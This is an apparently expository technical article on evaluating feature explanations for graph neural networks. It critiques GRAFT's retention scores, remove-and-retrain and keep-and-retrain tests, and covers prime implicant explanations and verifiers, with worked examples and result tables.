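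The choice of exemplars also matters. Step 1 favours unusual nodes because it always picks the one least like those already chosen. Armgaan and colleagues instead prefer nodes that are among the nearest neighbours of many others with the same predicted label. As Sahoo and Mishra write the formula, only the exemplar's own features change along the path, so a word that occurs in the papers the exemplar cites but not in the exemplar itself would score zero, however much the prediction depends on it.

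A language model can turn the top 15 features into a short description of the class. Human raters gave these descriptions average accuracy scores of 4.38 to 4.79 out of 5. However, the prompt includes the name of the class, so a language model could write a plausible description without the features. The raters saw each description next to the top five features, so they could judge whether the two matched but not whether the GNN uses those features.

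### Retention scores

Sahoo and Mishra tested the lists on 13 datasets with four kinds of GNN: GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own numbers separate from the average of its neighbours' numbers. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for 260 runs. The seed controls the model's starting weights and how the data is split into training and test nodes.

The retention score (Fid⁻ in the paper) measures how well the GNN classifies nodes when all but the 20 listed features are set to zero, so higher is better.

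| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 0.792 | 0.671 | 0.903 | 0.644 |
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.699 | 0.776 | 0.647 |
| CiteSeer | 0.674 | 0.733 | 0.775 | 0.439 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.432 | 0.140 | 0.541 | 0.106 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.134 |
| Cornell | 0.203 | 0.216 | 0.552 | 0.345 |
| Squirrel | 0.204 | 0.351 | 0.258 | 0.200 |

The best result is for GraphSAGE on Coauthor-CS, a co-authorship network where 20 features are 0.3% of the 6,805 available. The lowest scores are on the product networks and on heterophilic graphs such as Squirrel and Cornell, where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes.

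On Cora with a GCN, the score rises from 0.584 with 5 features to 0.680 with 10 and 0.793 with 20. It is still rising at 20, so more than 20 words are useful. Sahoo and Mishra write that the score rises with the number of features for all 13 datasets and all four architectures, but they report results for different numbers of features on only three datasets and one architecture. On one of those three, a small network of web pages from Wisconsin, the score falls from 0.238 with 5 features to 0.222 with 10 before it rises to 0.286.

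Combining the exemplars by taking their median instead of their mean lowers the Cora score from 0.793 to 0.338. Most words are missing from most exemplars, so their median is close to zero, while the mean can reflect a word that only a few exemplars contain.

### What the score measures

Sahoo and Mishra define the retention score both as the accuracy that remains with the listed features and as the fraction of the GNN's accuracy that remains. If a model's accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, the score is 0.4 by the first definition and 0.8 by the second.

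Their results are consistent with the scores being plain accuracy. Twenty random features score 0.068 on Coauthor-CS, which has 15 classes, 0.153 on Cora, which has 7, and 0.202 on Squirrel, which has 5, all close to 1 divided by the number of classes. A model that gives every node the same label scores exactly 1 divided by the number of classes when accuracy is averaged across classes, and the paper's appendix calls the score "class-averaged". If Squirrel's 0.202 were instead a fraction of an accuracy of about 0.3, the accuracy with random features would be 0.06, far below chance.

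A retention score should therefore be reported with the accuracy on the full input. Sahoo and Mishra report that accuracy elsewhere for some of their GraphSAGE models.

| Dataset | Same label for every node | 20 features per class | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 0.067 | 0.903 | 0.920 |
| CiteSeer | 0.167 | 0.775 | 0.655 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.125 | 0.262 | 0.895 |
| Cornell | 0.200 | 0.552 | 0.751 |
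| Squirrel | 0.200 | 0.258 | 0.315 |

On Coauthor-CS, the 20 features preserve nearly all of the accuracy. The Squirrel result looks less extreme than its low score suggests, because the model keeps about half of its advantage over chance, compared with less than a fifth on Photo. The comparison is rough because the last column may use ordinary rather than class-averaged accuracy.

The CiteSeer result is suspicious because the model is more accurate with 20 features than with all 3,703. Differences in how the two accuracies were averaged, or in which nodes they cover, might explain some of the gap. But accuracy would also rise if each paper kept only the features listed for its true class, because the choice of list would then reveal that class.

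In the three-node example, suppose the list for "machine learning" is "neural" and "network", and the list for "other" is just "gene". If all three papers contain "neural" and "gene" but not "network", the score is −1.5 and the model predicts "other". If their true label is "machine learning", the tester keeps "neural", the score becomes 0.5, and the model correctly predicts "machine learning". If their true label is "other", the tester keeps "gene", the score becomes −2.5, and the model correctly predicts "other". The papers contain the same words in both cases, but the prediction matches whichever label the tester used to choose the list.

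*Don't be fooled* (2023) calls this label leakage and shows that it can make accuracy higher on a subset than on all the features. Sahoo and Mishra don't say whether a node keeps the list for its true class or its predicted class, and they link to no code that would settle it. In their mathematical analysis, a node keeps the list for class $c$ when they compute the score for class $c$, and it would be easy to compute a class-averaged accuracy the same way, one true class at a time. So I think leakage is quite likely, though not certain.

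A tester could rule it out by giving every node the combined list for all classes. On Cora, the combined list would have roughly 115 words, judging by a separate experiment in which Sahoo and Mishra train a logistic regression on the combined lists.

Even without leakage, the retention score doesn't quite measure sufficiency. Like robust fidelity, it uses the true label, so a reduced input scores higher when it corrects one of the model's mistakes.

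### Word frequency does about as well

To see how much of the score depends on the ranking, Sahoo and Mishra also tested feature lists chosen without using the model. One baseline takes the 20 features with the highest average value among the training nodes of each class, which for word features are the most common words. The other picks 20 features at random.

| Dataset and model | GRAFT | Frequency | Random |
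|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 |
| Cora, GCN | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 |
| Amazon Computers, GraphSAGE | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 |
| Squirrel, GAT | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

On Coauthor-CS, where GRAFT has its best score, frequency does slightly better. Frequency also does better in the opposite test, where removing its list of features lowers accuracy by 0.206, compared with 0.168 for GRAFT's list. GRAFT clearly leads on PubMed and Computers, but its lead on Cora may not be real. Sahoo and Mishra label this comparison as seed 0, but GRAFT's 0.793 is an average over five seeds. Elsewhere they report 0.775 for seed 0, which is almost the same as frequency's score.

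The frequency list may be sufficient, since the GNN classifies most nodes correctly from those features. But a list made without any information about the model can pass this test, so a high score is poor evidence that GRAFT has found the features the model relies on when it has the full input. Sahoo and Mishra accept that the score measures whether the data contains features that distinguish the classes, but argue that GRAFT's lists reflect the model because they come from its gradients. Lists computed from gradients do depend on the model, but they can still be wrong about which features it relies on.

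Random features are also a weak baseline. When 20 words are drawn at random from thousands, most will be missing from any given paper, so the model receives a nearly blank input. Drawing them at random from the 200 most common words of the class would give a stronger baseline.

### Different lists with similar scores

If a class had one set of important features, repeated runs should find roughly the same list. Sahoo and Mishra measure the similarity between lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 features that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

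On Coauthor-CS, the overlap between lists from different seeds averages 0.158 over the four architectures, so two lists typically share only 5 or 6 of their 20 features. This alone doesn't show that the lists are wrong, because each seed produces a different model and the models may use different features.

A smaller experiment rules out that explanation. Sahoo and Mishra used one trained GCN for each of three datasets and chose the exemplars at random five times. Their attribution method was simpler, multiplying each feature by its gradient at the true input. The overlap between the resulting lists was 0.192 on Cora, or about 6 shared words out of 20, and 0.116 on CiteSeer, or about 4. Yet the random exemplars had slightly higher retention scores than GRAFT's usual ones, 0.776 against 0.756 on Cora and 0.563 against 0.533 on CiteSeer.

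So one model can have several quite different 20-word lists that pass the test about equally well. Sahoo and Mishra prefer their way of choosing exemplars because it always gives the same list for the same model. But any calculation without a random step does that, and always giving the same list hides the other lists without making the chosen one more accurate.

Overlap between seeds can be high even when the retention score is at or near chance. With a GIN on Squirrel, the overlap is 1.00, which Sahoo and Mishra include among their strongest results, but the retention score is 0.200, exactly chance. On Photo, a GIN has an overlap of 0.951 and a score of 0.134, where chance is 0.125. This could happen if, for instance, the attributions were all zero, because a sorting routine might then return the same 20 columns every time.

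I'm also wary of the overlap of 0.90 for a GCN on Cora, because the five models may have been almost identical. The retention score with 10 features had a spread of 0.000 across the five seeds, and changing only the exemplars lowered the overlap to 0.19.

### Do low scores mean that the model relies on structure?

Squirrel is a network of 5,201 Wikipedia articles. Each article's features record which nouns it contains, and its label is one of five levels of web traffic. Sahoo and Mishra take the dataset's low retention scores (0.20 to 0.35) as a sign that GNNs trained on it rely mainly on the links between articles.

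The test isn't well suited to show that a model relies on the graph's structure, because it leaves every link in place. Removing words should not harm a model that uses only the links, but in practice it might. A GNN passes information about links by passing features along them, and when nearly all the features are zero, the neighbours' messages are nearly identical. Low scores are therefore compatible with reliance on structure but don't demonstrate it. Shuffling the features among the nodes would be a better test, because the messages would still differ.

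The evidence could instead be spread over many words. Squirrel has 2,089 features, and the lists keep only 20 per class. Such a cut can lose a lot when a model is accurate, as the Photo results show. On Amazon Computers, Zorro needed about 276 features to preserve a GCN's typical prediction. Sahoo and Mishra blame weak evidence from many features for poor results on Photo and Coauthor-Physics in their logistic-regression experiment. Testing larger budgets on Squirrel would help settle this, but Sahoo and Mishra don't go above 20.

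It's also possible that the models aren't very good. The GraphSAGE model's accuracy on Squirrel was 0.315, so it had little accuracy to retain. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) measured how much the links help on this dataset.

| Model | Original Squirrel | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Features plus each node's list of links | 65.5% | 38.4% |
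| GCN | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 35.8% | 36.1% |
| GAT | 32.2% | 35.6% |

Standard GNNs do little better than a network that doesn't use the graph, and the GAT does slightly worse. The second row shows that the links contain a lot of information about the labels, but most of it comes from a flaw in the data. Platonov and colleagues found that more than half of the nodes duplicate another node's traffic and outgoing links, so a model can look up the answer in the training set. The standard GNNs apparently make little use of this. They are still weak without the duplicates. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) reports 34.8% for a GCN and 34.9% for a GAT.

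The removal test also counts against the structural reading, at least for GraphSAGE. Removing the 20 listed features lowered its accuracy on Squirrel by 0.064, more than half of its advantage over chance. The GCN's accuracy fell by only 0.007, but its retention score was 0.204, so the tests provide almost no evidence about what it uses.

Cornell shows more clearly that a model can have a low retention score and still depend heavily on features. A GCN's retention score on Cornell is 0.203, about the same as on Squirrel. But *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks To Do Node Classification?* (2021) reports that a network without access to the graph reaches 91.3% accuracy on Cornell, compared with 31.3% on Squirrel. The features on Cornell are very informative, and removing the listed ones lowered the GCN's accuracy by 0.216.

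### The injected-feature test

An experiment with a planted shortcut provides better evidence for GRAFT. Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature that equals 1 for 95% of nodes in one class and 5% of all other nodes, trained a new GNN on the altered data, and checked where the feature appeared in GRAFT's list for that class.

The feature ranked first in 9 of the 11 combinations of dataset and architecture tested. In the other two, both with GCNs, it ranked second on Actor and third on Squirrel. A random ranking of Squirrel's features would put it in the top 3 about once in 700 attempts. On Cora, the feature stayed in the top 20 even when 60% of the papers in the target class and 40% of the other papers had it.

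This is more informative than the retention scores because the tester has a good idea of what the model should have learned, though the model may not have learned it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, raises this as a general problem with planted answers. Here the feature predicts the class so well that a trained model would probably use it. Setting the feature to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy would confirm this.

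The test also can't distinguish GRAFT from ranking by word frequency. As Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge, a feature that 95% of a class shares would be at or near the top of a frequency list too. Filling the extra column with random values during training, and linking it to the class only afterwards, could tell the two apart. A frequency ranking would still place the feature near the top, but a ranking that reflects the model should not.

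The feature also appeared in the lists of other classes, including all four on Actor and all four on Squirrel when the model was a GCN. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the model partly relying on the feature outside the target class. I suspect the missing signs are also partly responsible. In another class, the feature is strong evidence against the class for the few nodes that have it, and GRAFT counts that evidence as importance. These nodes are also unusual for their class, so the search for distant exemplars is likely to select them. An auditor who reads such a list could conclude that the shortcut supports a class when it counts against it.

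The experiment covers only GCNs and GATs, with a single seed and one strong artificial feature at a time. It supports using GRAFT to look for a dominant shortcut, but it doesn't test whether the other 19 features on the list belong there.

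## Training a new model on the retained features

Nearly all of the tests so far use a model trained on the full input. A tester can instead train a new model on the retained features and measure its accuracy. A subset can pass either test and fail the other, because running the original model shows whether it makes the same prediction from the subset, while training a new one shows whether the subset holds enough information to learn the task.

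### Remove-and-retrain and keep-and-retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to compare explanation methods for image classifiers.

1. Train a model on the full inputs, and use the explanation method to rank the features of every training and test input.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked share of the features, such as 10% or 50%, with a fixed value. For images this is the average of each colour channel.
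3. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered training inputs. Hooker and colleagues do this five times, since training runs differ.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test inputs. The larger the fall, the better the ranking, and a random ranking serves as the baseline.

Keep-and-retrain (KAR) tests sufficiency by keeping the top-ranked features, replacing the rest, and training a new model on the modified data. The best ranking is the one that gives the new model the highest accuracy.

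Retraining avoids the out-of-distribution problem because the new model learns from altered inputs. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, where the original model's accuracy was 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new models trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop was therefore due to unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

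The same result makes KAR an easy test to pass. If a model trained on a random tenth of each image reaches most of the original accuracy, a model trained on the tenth that almost any method selects will too. Hooker and colleagues found that different methods had similar KAR scores, and that ROAR separated the methods much better.

### The new model may use different features

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the ranking. They argue that if accuracy falls after features are removed, the original model very likely used them. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the features didn't matter or other features carry the same information.

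An example with duplicated features shows how much this second possibility can hide. Suppose the words "neural" and "network" always occur together, and a paper is about machine learning exactly when it contains them. The original model uses only the first word. It computes the score 2 × neural − 0.5 and predicts "machine learning" when the score is above 0. With zero filling, the tests on a machine-learning paper give the following results.

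| Words available | Original model's label | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| only "neural" | stays the same | perfect |
| only "network" | changes | perfect |
| all except "neural" | changes | perfect |
| neither | changes | no better than guessing |

The word "network" passes the keep-and-retrain test although the original model ignores it. Removing "neural" does not reduce a new model's accuracy, so ROAR would rate "neural" as unimportant although the original model depends on it entirely. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy drops sharply once the last feature carrying the same information is removed. This can show that redundant features exist, but not which of them the original model used.

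Hooker and colleagues' experiment on artificial data has a related problem. Each example has 16 features, of which four contain a signal about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise. They deliberately rank the 12 features without a signal as most important. Accuracy falls quickly as these features are removed without retraining, but stays steady until all 12 are gone if the model is retrained. They conclude that only ROAR exposes the bad ranking. But the best linear model for this data gives the 12 features nonzero weights, because it uses them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. So the original model relies on them, which is why its accuracy falls early without retraining.

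A ranking can also score well on ROAR without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example where the label equals the first of two independent random bits. One ranking depends on the model and puts first whichever of the two bits the model's explanation picks out. Another ignores the model and always ranks the first bit highest. The second ranking scores better on ROAR because, after the first bit is removed, the remaining bit contains no information about the label.

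Song and colleagues found the same effect on real images. They blurred the importance scores so that nearby pixels received similar values, a step that cannot add information about the model. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that when every input has its own mask, the shape of the mask can reveal the class. In keep-and-retrain, this label leakage makes a subset look more informative than it is.

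### Zorro's features on Cora

Funke and colleagues avoided this leak by keeping the same words for every paper. They explained a GCN's prediction for each training node of Cora, summed the feature masks, and kept the $k$ words with the highest totals. They then trained a new GCN on those words, with the same training nodes and all the links, and averaged the results of 20 runs. They call this ROAR, but it is keep-and-retrain because it keeps the top words.

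With Zorro's masks at the stricter target of 0.98, a model trained on ten words reached a test accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for all 1,433. With 100 words, accuracy was within 0.01 of the accuracy with all the words. A short list of words for the whole dataset is therefore enough to learn most of the task, although Zorro chose the words separately for each prediction.

On the original GCN, GNNExplainer's soft masks preserved far more labels than the gradient method's did, but the gradient method did better after retraining. Funke and colleagues suspect this is because GNNExplainer's masks are nearly uniform, which gives little basis for choosing the top ten features.

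The new GCN still has every citation link, so the 0.72 is not due to the ten words alone. Azizpour, Navarro and Segarra trained a GCN on Cora with random noise in place of the words, and it reached 82.9%, compared with 85.8% with the real words. Their set-up was evidently more favourable than that of Funke and colleagues, whose full model reached only 79%. A retrained GNN can therefore do well on features that contain no information about the papers. Without a baseline of ten randomly chosen words, it is hard to tell how much Zorro's choice of words contributed.

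### Logistic regression on GRAFT's features

Sahoo and Mishra combine GRAFT's feature lists for all classes and train a logistic regression on those features. This linear classifier uses only a node's own features and ignores the graph's links. As baselines, they train the same classifier on the most frequent features of each class and on all features. The last column gives the accuracy of a GNN with the full input.

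| Dataset | Share kept | GRAFT's features | Frequent features | All features | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 8% | 0.496 | 0.486 | 0.468 | 0.785 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 1% | 0.708 | 0.784 | 0.881 | 0.935 |
| Amazon Photo | 17% | 0.686 | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.895 |
| Wisconsin | 4% | 0.777 | 0.863 | 0.726 | 0.741 |
| Squirrel | 5% | 0.271 | 0.185 | 0.281 | 0.315 |

On Cora, a model trained on 8% of the words does slightly better than one trained on all of them. The subset can't contain more information than the full vocabulary, so the likely reason is overfitting, in which a classifier with too many inputs fits chance patterns in its training data. On Coauthor-Physics, a model trained on 1% of the features scores 17 points lower than one trained on all of them, whereas choosing the most frequent features would have lowered the score by only 10.

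Sahoo and Mishra point out that GRAFT's features beat the frequent ones on four of the six datasets in their main comparison. Across the ten datasets in their appendix, each method does better on five. GRAFT's largest lead is on Squirrel, where the frequent features do worse than random guessing among five classes.

They call this the cleanest test of whether GRAFT finds features that distinguish the classes. It may well be, but it provides little evidence about the GNN. On Photo, the original GraphSAGE model scored only 0.262 when it had to classify nodes from the listed features, while a logistic regression trained on the combined lists reached 0.686 without any links. The features contain much more information than the original model could extract from them in isolation. (Part of the gap may come from the combined lists being longer than the list for any one class.)

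The test can also understate a feature's value to a GNN. A word that matters mainly when it occurs in cited papers is of little use to a classifier that doesn't take those papers as input.

### Retraining with edges removed

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, adapt ROAR to edges and leave the node features unchanged. They remove the top 10% of the edges according to an explanation method, then the top 20%, and so on. At each level they fine-tune the original GNN on the reduced graphs instead of training a new one from scratch. The score at level $t$ is the resulting error rate:

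$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t)$$

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards methods whose first removals do the most damage:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

EdgeRank is 0.3 if removing the first 10% of the edges lowers accuracy by 30 points. It is 0.06 if the same drop occurs only when the share of edges removed rises from 80% to 90%.

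Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on synthetic graphs whose class depends on an attached house or grid pattern. They ranked the edges in reverse, so that the irrelevant ones were removed first. Accuracy still fell without fine-tuning, but it held steady with fine-tuning, as it should when only irrelevant edges are missing.

Amara and colleagues then found that several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, removed edges that were less informative than those removed by a random ranking. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did better. However, on every dataset except Benzene, random removal did about as much damage as removing the known correct explanation. The researchers attribute this to correlations between edges, since losing a few edges of a pattern can spoil the whole pattern. A method that only matches the random ranking may therefore be better than that result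 suggests.

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma et al., 2023) applies both versions of the test to graphs. It divides the accuracy of a GNN trained only on the explanation subgraphs by the accuracy of the original GNN, and does the same for a GNN trained on what the explanations leave out. Accuracy stayed high even without the edges that the explanations rated most important, and the paper concludes that the methods hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. But accuracy would also stay high if the remaining edges carried the same information as the removed ones, even if the explanations were right about the original model.

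### Choosing features during training

Some methods select features during training, so there is no earlier model to explain. Azizpour and colleagues, for example, remove half of the remaining features every 50 passes through the training data, dropping those whose shuffling barely reduces performance. On Texas, a small network of university web pages, accuracy was 82.7% with all 1,703 features, 72.4% after four rounds of removal (6.25% of the features) and 70.3% after six (1.56%, or about 27 features). They warn that shuffling can overstate the importance of correlated features.

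They also compared ways of choosing features by training new GNNs on the selected features. On Amazon Computers, every selection method, including random choice, gave an accuracy between 88.3% and 90.3%, compared with 90.6% for all features. But when Sahoo and Mishra kept 20 features per class and ran an unchanged GNN of the same type, a GIN, it scored 0.106, about chance level for ten classes. The comparison is loose because the two experiments may have kept different numbers of features, but the gap is large. A new model can adapt to almost any selection by relying on the links.

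Dual-Net, which Maurya, Liu and Murata describe in *Feature selection* (2023), selects whole versions of the feature table rather than single words. It first computes seven versions. One contains each node's own features, and the other six combine features from nodes up to one, two or three steps away, with or without the node itself. It then trains in three stages.

1. A classifier trains on random combinations of the tables, while a second network, the selector, learns to predict the classifier's loss from the combination in use.
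2. The selector's gradients show which tables look most useful. The method samples combinations of these and keeps training on the ones with the lowest loss on held-out nodes.
3. The classifier finishes training on the best combination found.

On Squirrel, Dual-Net reached 74.0%, compared with 64.7% for a similar classifier that used all seven tables, though duplicated articles in this dataset may account for part of the gain. Dual-Net mostly selected tables that leave out the node's own features. On Cora, the two classifiers scored almost the same, at 87.8% and 87.5%. The selection shows which neighbourhoods help with the task, but every selected table still contains the full vocabulary.

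### When both tests agree

If the original model keeps its prediction on a subset, that rules out the case of "network" in the table above, where the information is present but the model does not use it. The prediction could still have survived only through a quirk, such as the model giving blank inputs the right label, but this is less likely if a new model can also learn the task from the subset.

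Agreement is therefore evidence that the subset contains real information about the labels and that the original model can use it when the rest is missing. It does not establish whether the model relies on the subset when it has the full input. For example, if the original score were neural + network − 0.5, either word alone would pass both tests, and neither result would show that the model also uses the other word.

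On Coauthor-CS, the most frequent features of each class come close to passing both tests. The original GraphSAGE model scored 0.924 with only those features, and a logistic regression trained on them reached 0.763, compared with 0.812 with all 6,805 features. Sahoo and Mishra chose these features by counting, without running the GNN.

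## Subsets that are guaranteed to be sufficient

A test with random values can miss a rare exception, so a proof of sufficiency has to cover every possible filling. In the three-node example, if "gene" appears in 1% of random fillings, there is a 37% chance that 100 fillings never include it. Keeping only "neural" then gets a perfect score, although "gene" would change the label. A perfect score on 100 fillings gives 95% confidence only that the label stays the same at least 97% of the time.

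A prime implicant explanation comes with such a proof. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason. Let $\mathcal{A}(X)$ be the set of all inputs that the allowed changes can produce from $X$. A subset $S$ guarantees the label if

$$\Phi(X') = \Phi(X) \quad \text{for every } X' \in \mathcal{A}(X) \text{ with } X'_S = X_S$$

It is a prime implicant explanation if, in addition, no smaller subset of $S$ guarantees the label.

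To check the second condition, it is enough to try dropping each element on its own, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. This works because adding an element to a subset that guarantees the label can't break the guarantee, since less of the input can then vary. A subset of 20 elements therefore needs 20 checks instead of about a million.

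### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give a simple algorithm for finding such a subset.

1. Start with all the features at their true values.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the others still guarantee the label when this one can vary too.
3. If they do, drop the feature for good. If they don't, keep it.
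4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

The algorithm needs to test each feature only once, because if it can't drop a feature early on, it can't drop it later, when fewer of the other features are fixed.

Step 2 requires a solver. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into constraints and use the solver to search for an input that has the retained values but gets a different label. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the retained values guarantee the label.

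In the three-node example, the score is neural + network − 2 × gene − 0.5, and the papers contain "neural" and "network" but not "gene". Suppose each word can be 0 or 1, with the same value at all three nodes. Trying the words in the order "neural", "network", "gene" gives the following result.

| Word to drop | Words still fixed | Worst case | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neural | network, gene | neural = 0 | 0.5 | drop |
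| network | gene | neural = 0, network = 0 | −0.5 | keep |
| gene | network | neural = 0, gene = 1 | −1.5 | keep |

The algorithm returns "network" and "gene". If it tries deleting "network" first, it returns "neural" and "gene". Both pairs are prime implicant explanations, and only the order of deletion determines which one the user sees.

The word "gene" is in both explanations, although none of the papers contains it. Huang and colleagues show that if changing one feature alone can change the label, that feature is in every prime implicant explanation, so a single check can identify such features.

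Now suppose the only allowed change is to delete words that are present. "Gene" can no longer appear, so "neural" alone guarantees the label, with a score of at least 0.5. The model and the papers are the same as before, but the explanation no longer includes "gene", the word that could overturn the prediction. A guarantee is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the allowed changes.

For numeric features, the allowed changes are often given as a range. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets each feature vary between a lower and an upper limit, while *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) guarantees the label only close to the original input. A narrow range makes little sense for word features, because changing a feature by at most 0.1 can't add or remove a word. The guarantee then doesn't cover any real edit to a paper.

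### Subset-minimal and smallest explanations

A sufficient subset from which nothing can be dropped isn't always the smallest one possible. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call the first kind subset-minimal and the second cardinally minimal.

The three-node example illustrates the difference if each of the nine entries in the feature table can change separately. Suppose an explanation keeps $k$ of the six "neural" and "network" entries and leaves $g$ of the three "gene" entries free. In the worst case, the free "neural" and "network" entries are 0 and the free "gene" entries are 1, so the score is $(k - 2g)/3 - 0.5$. This is positive only if $k$ is at least $2g + 2$.

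| "Gene" entries kept | "Neural" and "network" entries needed | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |

No entry can be dropped from any of these explanations, but their sizes differ. The deletion algorithm returns seven entries if it tries removing the "gene" entries first and five if it tries removing them last. If words can only be deleted, two entries are enough.

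Ignatiev and colleagues use the solver's counterexamples to find the smallest explanation. In the version with three whole columns, the search could go as follows.

1. Propose the empty subset. The solver changes the label by removing "neural" and "network", so every explanation must contain at least one of these two words.
2. Propose "neural", a smallest subset that meets this requirement. The solver changes the label by adding "gene", so every explanation must also contain "gene".
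3. Propose "neural" and "gene". The solver finds no counterexample, so this is a smallest explanation.

Here the search needs three calls to the solver, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features. The deletion algorithm always needs one call per feature.

For neural networks, finding the smallest explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, and $\Sigma_2^P$ is believed to be a harder complexity class than NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem is easy to check, but checking a proposed subset here means showing that no altered input changes the prediction, which is itself a hard problem. Decision trees are simpler models, and according to Bassan and colleagues, a subset-minimal explanation of one can be found in polynomial time, but finding the smallest explanation is still NP-hard.

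### Guarantees for a linear GNN

Checking whether a subset is sufficient is easy if the model is linear. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, use this to explain simple graph convolution (SGC), a GCN without the nonlinear steps between layers. They write that nobody had applied abductive explanations directly to GNNs before.

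In an SGC, each word in each paper adds a fixed amount to the predicted class's lead over a rival class $c'$. For word $j$ in paper $u$, call this amount $w_{u,j,c'}$. It is the strength with which paper $u$ reaches the target paper, multiplied by the difference between the word's weights for the two classes. If $C$ is the set of all words present in the neighbourhood, each counted once per paper, the smallest possible lead is

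$$\text{lead}(c', S) = \sum_{(u,j) \in S} w_{u,j,c'} + \sum_{(u,j) \in C \setminus S} \min(0, w_{u,j,c'})$$

The second sum gives the worst case, in which every word outside the subset that helps the predicted class is removed and every one that hurts it stays. If the predicted class's lead over each rival class still stays at or above zero, the subset is sufficient. The deletion algorithm can use this formula instead of a solver.

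Cavalcante and Rocha trained SGCs that use nodes up to two links from the target, and computed an explanation for every node in four datasets. The sizes below are numbers of entries, where an entry is one feature at one node.

| Dataset | Nodes | Median size | Mean size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (synthetic) | 700 | 2 | 4.0 | 31 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 32 | 67.4 | 2,426 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 35 | 61.7 | 1,238 |
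| PubMed | 19,717 | 292 | 629.2 | 45,288 |

A typical explanation on Cora is short enough to read and similar in size to Zorro's typical explanation of a GCN, which has 28 entries (7 words in each of 4 papers). Zorro, however, allows words to be added and offers no proof. On PubMed, even the median explanation is too long to be much use to a person. Cavalcante and Rocha attribute the very long explanations to a few nodes with many links.

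Some of these explanations may be longer than necessary, because the algorithm tries to drop words in a fixed order. Suppose there is one rival, four words add 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the lead, and the retained words must add up to at least 3. If the algorithm starts with the strongest word, it drops that word and has to keep the other three. Starting with the weakest words would let it keep only the strongest.

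The guarantee also covers only deleting words. Cavalcante and Rocha say at one point that it holds whatever values the other entries take, but their formula never adds an absent word. In the three-node example, the same procedure would return two entries, such as "neural" in two of the papers, but adding "gene" would still change the label.

Cavalcante and Rocha then train a decision tree to predict the SGC's label from the words in each explanation. On Cora, its rules match the SGC for 90.7% of test nodes, compared with 78.6% for an earlier rule-based method. However, the algorithm chose those words to preserve the label that the tree predicts, so the words can reveal the label. The same kind of label leakage can affect GRAFT's retention scores. The earlier method didn't have this advantage, and the rules themselves have no guarantee.

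### Verifiers for nonlinear GNNs

For most GNNs, each check in the deletion algorithm needs a verifier, a program that either proves the label can't change or finds an input change that alters it. Existing GNN verifiers mainly test robustness against attacks, where an attacker can make a limited number of changes anywhere in the graph. An explanation needs the same kind of proof, but with unlimited changes outside the retained subset and none inside it.

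In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) introduced GNNev, a verifier that handles changes to features as well as added and deleted edges. They tested it on three-layer GraphSAGE models with a limit of 300 seconds per task. In one experiment, GNNev checked whether deleting up to two edges could make a particular rival class overtake the predicted one. It solved every task within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer.

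These times are practical for a single check but not for an explanation. If checking each of Cora's 1,433 words took as long as the slowest of these tasks, one explanation would take about 16 hours. The checks could be even harder, since hundreds of words might vary at once.

With the single check of Huang and colleagues, GNNev's results can show that an explanation must include a particular feature. One feature in Amazon, a fraud-detection dataset, is username length. When GNNev let only this feature vary, between 1 and 10, the prediction could change for 29.1% of the nodes tested on a model that averages over neighbours. For those nodes, every explanation that guarantees the label over this range must include username length. A user would probably want to know that, since usernames are easy to change.

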